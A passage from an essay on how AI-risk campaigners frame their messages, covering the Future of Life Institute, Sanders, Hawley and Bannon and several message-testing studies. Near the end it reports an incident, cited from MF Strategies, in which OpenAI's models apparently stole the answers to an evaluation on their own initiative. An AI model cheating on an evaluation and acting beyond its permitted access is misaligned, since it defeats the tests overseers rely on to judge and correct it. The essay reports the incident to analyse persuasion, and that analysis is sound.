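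Transformer also argues that a broad movement would give frightened people a better outlet than violence. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old and accused him of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He had written about extinction risk. But many of those who cheered the attack online had no connection with the extinction debate, so popular anger at AI companies may be no safer than fear of extinction. Sherman had lost a job at the Center for AI Safety after a clip emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would want to shut the race down.

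### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks, runs both kinds of campaign at once. It published the 2023 letter that asked for a pause in AI development. On 22 October 2025 it released a statement, available on its website, calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until it has broad scientific and public backing. The signatories ranged from Prince Harry to Steve Bannon (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*).

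Less than four months later the Institute began a campaign about work and family, and was prepared to spend up to $8 million on it. Hardin (2026) announced in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* that the campaign would start in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. He quoted Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In one advertisement, quoted by The National (2026), a narrator wonders whether real friends, teachers and first dates will still shape the next generation. Hardin's announcement mentions extreme risks only in the standard description of the Institute at the end.

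The Institute has continued to work on both subjects since. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, from March 2026, demands a prohibition on superintelligence and includes a clause against companies that exploit children's emotional attachment to AI. In the same month, Florida's governor told state agencies to work with the Institute on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companions. In September, more than 650 people came to its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, according to the Future of Life Institute. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that two parents there described what chatbots had told their children before the children killed themselves, and that other sessions dealt with autonomous weapons and superintelligence.

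The Institute had warned about superintelligence long before it ran its advertisement about first dates, so it hasn't kept its larger worry secret. But a viewer in Iowa who sees only the advertisement won't learn of that worry. The Institute could fairly easily find out how many viewers went on to sign the superintelligence statement, which would be direct evidence on whether gateway framing works.

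### Sanders, Hawley and Bannon

In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, a left-wing independent, starts with jobs and goes on to teenagers' AI companions, surveillance, deepfakes and electricity bills before he reaches Hinton's warning that AI could wipe out humanity. The subheading also puts extinction last: "It kills jobs, equality, connection, democracy and maybe the human race." Sanders calls there for a halt to building data centres. On 3 September 2026 he went much further and demanded "a permanent BAN on superintelligence" (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). His bill would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett (2026) in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

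Sanders probably knew the extinction argument well and chose to put it last, rather than coming to it through concern about jobs. He had met Yudkowsky and Soares in February, and a draft bill of March 2026 from Senator Sanders's office (2026) already quoted the call to prohibit superintelligence.

When Senator Sanders and his ally Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced their plan to halt data centres, she spoke of "the existential harm AI poses to our society" (Senator Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). She had just mentioned surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills, so she may not have meant extinction. A voter could also support the bill without thinking about extinction.

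Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, seems to care about present harms for their own sake. He said in Axios' *Sen. Hawley says AI profits don't justify "destroying children's lives"* (2026) that "the first thing we need to do" is stop chatbots from targeting children. In his June article he called AI a tool that people can use for good or ill, and wrote that its most dangerous frontier "is your child's bedroom". His larger fear is of what people will do to one another, and he described the final stake in C.S. Lewis's words as "the conquest of some men by other men". In 2025 he attacked transhumanism, the project of using technology to transcend the human condition, because it "rejects the common man's worth" (Senator Hawley's office's *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5* (2025)).

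Even so, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal have a bill for a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. When they pressed for a vote on it in September 2026, they cited "rogue AI agent swarms" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). So a politician who puts children first may well support rules on advanced AI. But Hawley argued for those rules by warning of AI out of control, and that argument doesn't seem to have come from his work on chatbots.

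Steve Bannon warned of "mass unemployment, particularly among entry-level people under 30" in Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* (2025). He also told The Harvard Salient that parents would soon have to ask, "am I a homo sapien or an enhanced Homo Sapien?" At the Institute's assembly, he spoke right after Sanders, praised the senator's summary of the risk, and described "the bottomless pit abyss of the downside".

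Sanders and Bannon agree that the AI companies have too much power, and each can reach that view from concern about jobs, children or superintelligence. Ben Cumming, the Institute's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that figures as far apart as these two were "fighting for the same thing", though they want different policies. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders wants a treaty with China, while Bannon wants to cut China off from American chips. Sanders also wants Congress to act, whereas Bannon would rather Trump did so by executive order.

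### Objections to gateway framing

Many people find gateway framing dishonest. Someone who mainly fears that AI will kill everyone, but talks only about deepfakes, is withholding the reason that would matter most to the audience if it is true. Defenders usually reply that nobody gives every reason in the first sentence, and that a speaker can sincerely care about both harms. This is a good defence of Sanders, who gets to extinction within the same article, but a weaker one of a campaign whose audience never hears about extinction. Withholding the main reason also carries a practical risk. The investor Marc Andreessen already dismisses efforts to publicise AI risks as "propaganda" paid for by "unaccountable dark money", and undisclosed motives make that accusation easier to believe.

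Vivid cases raise another problem of honesty. Trippenbach and colleagues recognise that a story like Adam Raine's leads people to think such deaths are more common than they may be, and recommend telling such stories however rare the cases are. A careful speaker could give the numbers along with the story, though that might weaken the story's effect.

Some campaigners think the indirect approach is unnecessary. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) says that people advised ControlAI to focus on "current issues" and that its success with British lawmakers proved them wrong. But advocates of gateway framing worry mostly about voters.

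New supporters may also want laws that don't address extinction. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a popular movement will take up everybody's complaints and drop extinction from its demands. Hawley, for example, wants data centre owners to supply their own power, protect household electricity rates and safeguard local water. If they did, many data-centre protesters would be satisfied, and the companies could go on building more powerful systems. McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the groups that take part will shape the laws. Blocking data centres might slow AI down whatever the protesters' reasons, at least until the companies built elsewhere.

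A coalition also attracts people who are put off by the extinction argument. Some people who worry about present harms think that argument is wrong and helps AI companies advertise. They would not join a movement about preventing extinction, but might well join one about jobs and children. They are also the people most likely to leave when a speaker who started with present harms brings up extinction. PauseAI's failure to recruit artists through copyright suggests that many could not be recruited this way at all.

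Finally, warning about AI might become one party's cause. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax in September 2026, which makes it harder for Republicans to say otherwise. Present harms can divide the parties too. Ocasio-Cortez began her list with surveillance by the immigration authorities, which few Republicans would count as a harm. Harms to children look less divisive. The best evidence is Hawley's GUARD Act, which would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots solicit children sexually or coach them towards self-harm. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by 22 votes to none in April 2026, but in June Hawley was still complaining of pressure to keep it from a vote in the full Senate.

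## What experiments on messages have found

Some scholars of present harms object to warnings that begin with extinction because they fear that talk of a future catastrophe takes attention away from people AI is hurting now. Researchers have tested this claim on a larger scale than almost any other in the dispute.

### The distraction argument

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who study the ethics of AI, criticised the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asking for an AI pause, which had cited their work. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as watermarks on synthetic media. But Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them as saying that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those proposals and steered the discussion towards imagined "powerful digital minds". *Statement from the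 listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, attributes the real harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems".

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies how AI affects society, said that the letter's focus on long-term risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now", according to the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*. Her claim is mainly about institutions. Legislatures have limited time and regulators have limited staff, so a hearing on superintelligence may displace one on hiring software. Later that year, civil society groups at the British government's AI Safety Summit warned, in a statement on the AI Now Institute's website, that treating a narrow part of the AI industry as the main experts on risk would concentrate power further.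 Like advocates of gateway framing, they also described laws on today's harms as the groundwork for handling later ones.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI as a threat to humanity distracts people from its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about the threat to humanity. Another group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

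The extinction headlines made people slightly more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the average rating rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently, and in the first experiment, readers of the extinction headlines rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing them.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correcting for the number of tests, Hoes and Gilardi found about a one in twenty chance of seeing a difference that large if there were no real effect. The larger third experiment showed no such drop. But it included no Britons, who made up half of the second sample, so a small effect in Britain remains possible.

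Participants in the third experiment also rated the impact of existential risks, if they happened, about the same as the impact of immediate harms. Someone who pictured everyone dying would presumably rate that far above biased software. Perhaps participants rated immediate harms so high that the scale left little room above them, or perhaps they didn't take the catastrophes literally. Not taking them literally would help explain why so many people tell pollsters that extinction is likely but rank AI below other issues.

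The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make individuals stop caring about present harms. They can't show what years of such headlines would do, and they didn't measure funding or legislators' time, which are the focus of Myers West's complaint. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as human, makes the same distinction. California's legislature passed laws on companion chatbots and on catastrophic risk in the same year, which is a little evidence that institutions can address both, but it doesn't rule out distraction elsewhere.

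### Which message moves people

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which warnings would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans, using 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Each participant saw each message about 3.3 times on average.

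The method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from calling everything important. Jobs came first, children second, and weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Existential risk came last overall but fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds, so Trippenbach and colleagues overstate their result when they call it the worst theme "across all demographics".

With only three messages per theme, one poor message can lower the average considerably. In the mental health theme, a line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality did very badly. Without it, the theme would have scored zero, meaning people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often. A poor message may also have lowered extinction's score, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its style. A reluctance to think about death can't fully explain extinction's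 result either, because weapons of mass destruction also kill on a huge scale and did better than inequality.

A ranking cannot show that a message has no effect. If all 18 messages made people more likely to sign a petition, one of them would still come last. Trippenbach and colleagues did not include a group that saw no messages, and they did not count signatures or letters, so their conclusion that extinction messages "fail to mobilize concern or action" goes further than their evidence. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs, the top theme, but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position.

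Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. In March 2026 it ran a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology founder who favours opening with present harms, gives some of the scores on the resulting index. Environmental damage scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

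The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the Lab scaled the others against the most mobilising harm. If so, a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of readers acted. The scores also don't show how large the gap between first and last is in practice. An index could make the gap look very large even if the environmental text made people only slightly more willing to act than the extinction text did.

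More than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the trial. Signatures are much better evidence of mobilisation than stated intentions, but the post gives only the overall figure, which doesn't show whether readers of the environmental text signed more often than readers of the extinction text. If the two groups signed at nearly the same rate, the low score for extinction would matter little to a campaigner who collects signatures.

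The Lab planned eight groups for each national study, according to its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where projects seek donations. If the British trial kept to that plan, each group had about 430 people. With a quarter of them signing, the difference between two groups would have to be about six percentage points to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the trial. That may favour present harms, since people can easily be angry with a company that drains their water. But a speaker could also make an audience angry by naming the companies racing towards superintelligence and accusing them of gambling with everyone's life.

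Worry was a poorer guide to willingness to act. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reports that AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern in the Lab's research, and infers that it is the issue most likely to prompt protest. If that research is the same trial, the inference fails, because environmental damage scored highest on the index of willingness to act.

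Extinction ranked last in both the British trial and the Seismic test, despite their different methods and countries. Jobs ranked first in the Seismic test but well behind the environment in the British trial, perhaps partly because Trippenbach and colleagues did not test an environmental theme. The British result also fits poorly with gateway framing, because the environment is only distantly related to superintelligence.

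People can also be wrong about which messages will move them. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes an advertising trial that Ganga Shreedhar, Joshua Hinton and Laura Thomas-Walters worked on with the climate group Extinction Rebellion. The trial reached more than 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff, each of whom saw one version of an advertisement in the week before a local talk. Some versions used urgent wording that told people to act, and others invited them politely. Focus groups had said they preferred the polite wording, but the urgent wording drew more engagement on Facebook. It worked best with pictures of climate damage such as flooding.

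The trial tested tone and pictures rather than subjects, so it doesn't show that Facebook advertisements about extinction would do better than ones about jobs. Clicking on an advertisement is also a small commitment. But the trial weakens the Seismic ranking, which depends on people's own judgment of what they find compelling. The results give some support to campaigners on both sides, since blunt instructions worked and so did pictures of damage people could see.

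A headline or a one-line message also leaves very little room for the extinction argument. Soares had much more time on 11 March 2026, when he spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes answering arguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and another 13 taking questions from the audience. Before and after the event, the two men asked the audience to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if AI companies went largely unimpeded.

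Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, could match the two surveys for 89 of the roughly 180 people present, and they compare those people's answers. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because people chose among seven ranges and the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times.

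| Previous familiarity with the argument | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their estimates most, as supporters of extinction-first messaging would hope. But these newcomers were unusual, because they had chosen to attend a talk on a book with an alarming title and their estimates beforehand were about as high as other attendees'. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%, though their question did not include the assumption that companies went unimpeded.

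Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, and some people may have raised their answers because they had just heard a speaker argue for a high number. Soares was also studying the effect of his own talk. The survey is still evidence against the idea that people refuse to consider the extinction argument, at least when they have come to hear it. It didn't measure whether anyone later wrote to a legislator. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, but it had little room to rise.

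### Testing the gateway

These results concern messages on their own, but gateway framing depends on one message preparing people for another. Hoes and Gilardi have data on part of this, because one of their groups read only about immediate harms and then also rated existential risks. Their article plots those ratings but discusses only the effects of the extinction headlines. The data are public, so others could check whether the headlines about immediate harms made people more worried about extinction.

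Hoes and Gilardi used factor analysis, which finds answers that tend to go together, and found that ratings of existential risks and immediate risks formed two separate groups. In Travis M.'s survey, by contrast, people's worries tended to go together. The two studies asked different questions, so either pattern may be real.

The closest thing to a test of the full sequence comes from Engagious, a company that tests messages on audiences. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, in late July and August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they are reacting as they listen. Engagious doesn't say who paid for the work, how many people took part or what scores they gave.

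Engagious expected gateway framing to work and to prepare listeners for a call for regulation. The script it eventually recommended has four steps:

1. Present problems, such as jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. Emerging problems, which it illustrates with a recent incident.
3. Future problems, in which people use AI to cause catastrophic harm or gain control over others, or AI becomes a threat by itself.
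4. Regulations to deal with all of these.

In the first round, the script tried to make catastrophe believable by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Gateway framing depends most on this step from present harms to catastrophe, and talking about jobs and children first had not earned enough trust for conservatives to accept the warning. The result also counts against Soares's advice to cite the heads of AI companies, at least with a conservative audience.

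Between the rounds, details of the attack on Hugging Face became public. According to MF Strategies' *The Impact*, OpenAI's models had acted on their own initiative to steal the answers to an evaluation. Engagious replaced the company leaders' warnings with this story and saw what it called a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Risks that had seemed like conjecture in July now seemed plausible to them.

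The incident probably accounts for much of the improvement, but Engagious also made other changes to the script. It acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by naming films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users didn't believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Engagious can't separate the incident's effect from those of the other changes because no group heard the new script without the incident.

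No group heard about extinction first, so the opening about jobs and children may have helped, or it may have been unnecessary once the speaker had a real case of AI escaping control. If it was unnecessary, that would favour the approach of MIRI's *Do not accept* campaign. Even the successful script only partly tests whether starting with present harms makes people more receptive to warnings about extinction, because two of its three future dangers involved people misusing AI, and the threat from AI itself came last.

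Participants in the first round supported the six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These were government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents, a "kill switch" for a crisis, tighter controls on exports of AI chips, freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress did nothing, and more say for citizens over data centres. A campaigner who wants only rules like these therefore has a good reason to leave extinction out of the speech. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently.

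None of the six measures would stop a company from building superintelligence, so their popularity doesn't settle MIRI's argument about a worldwide halt. The closest evidence comes from some of the conservative men, who feared that the United States would restrain itself while China did not. Most of them favoured a binding international agreement, though Engagious doesn't say what they wanted the agreement to forbid.
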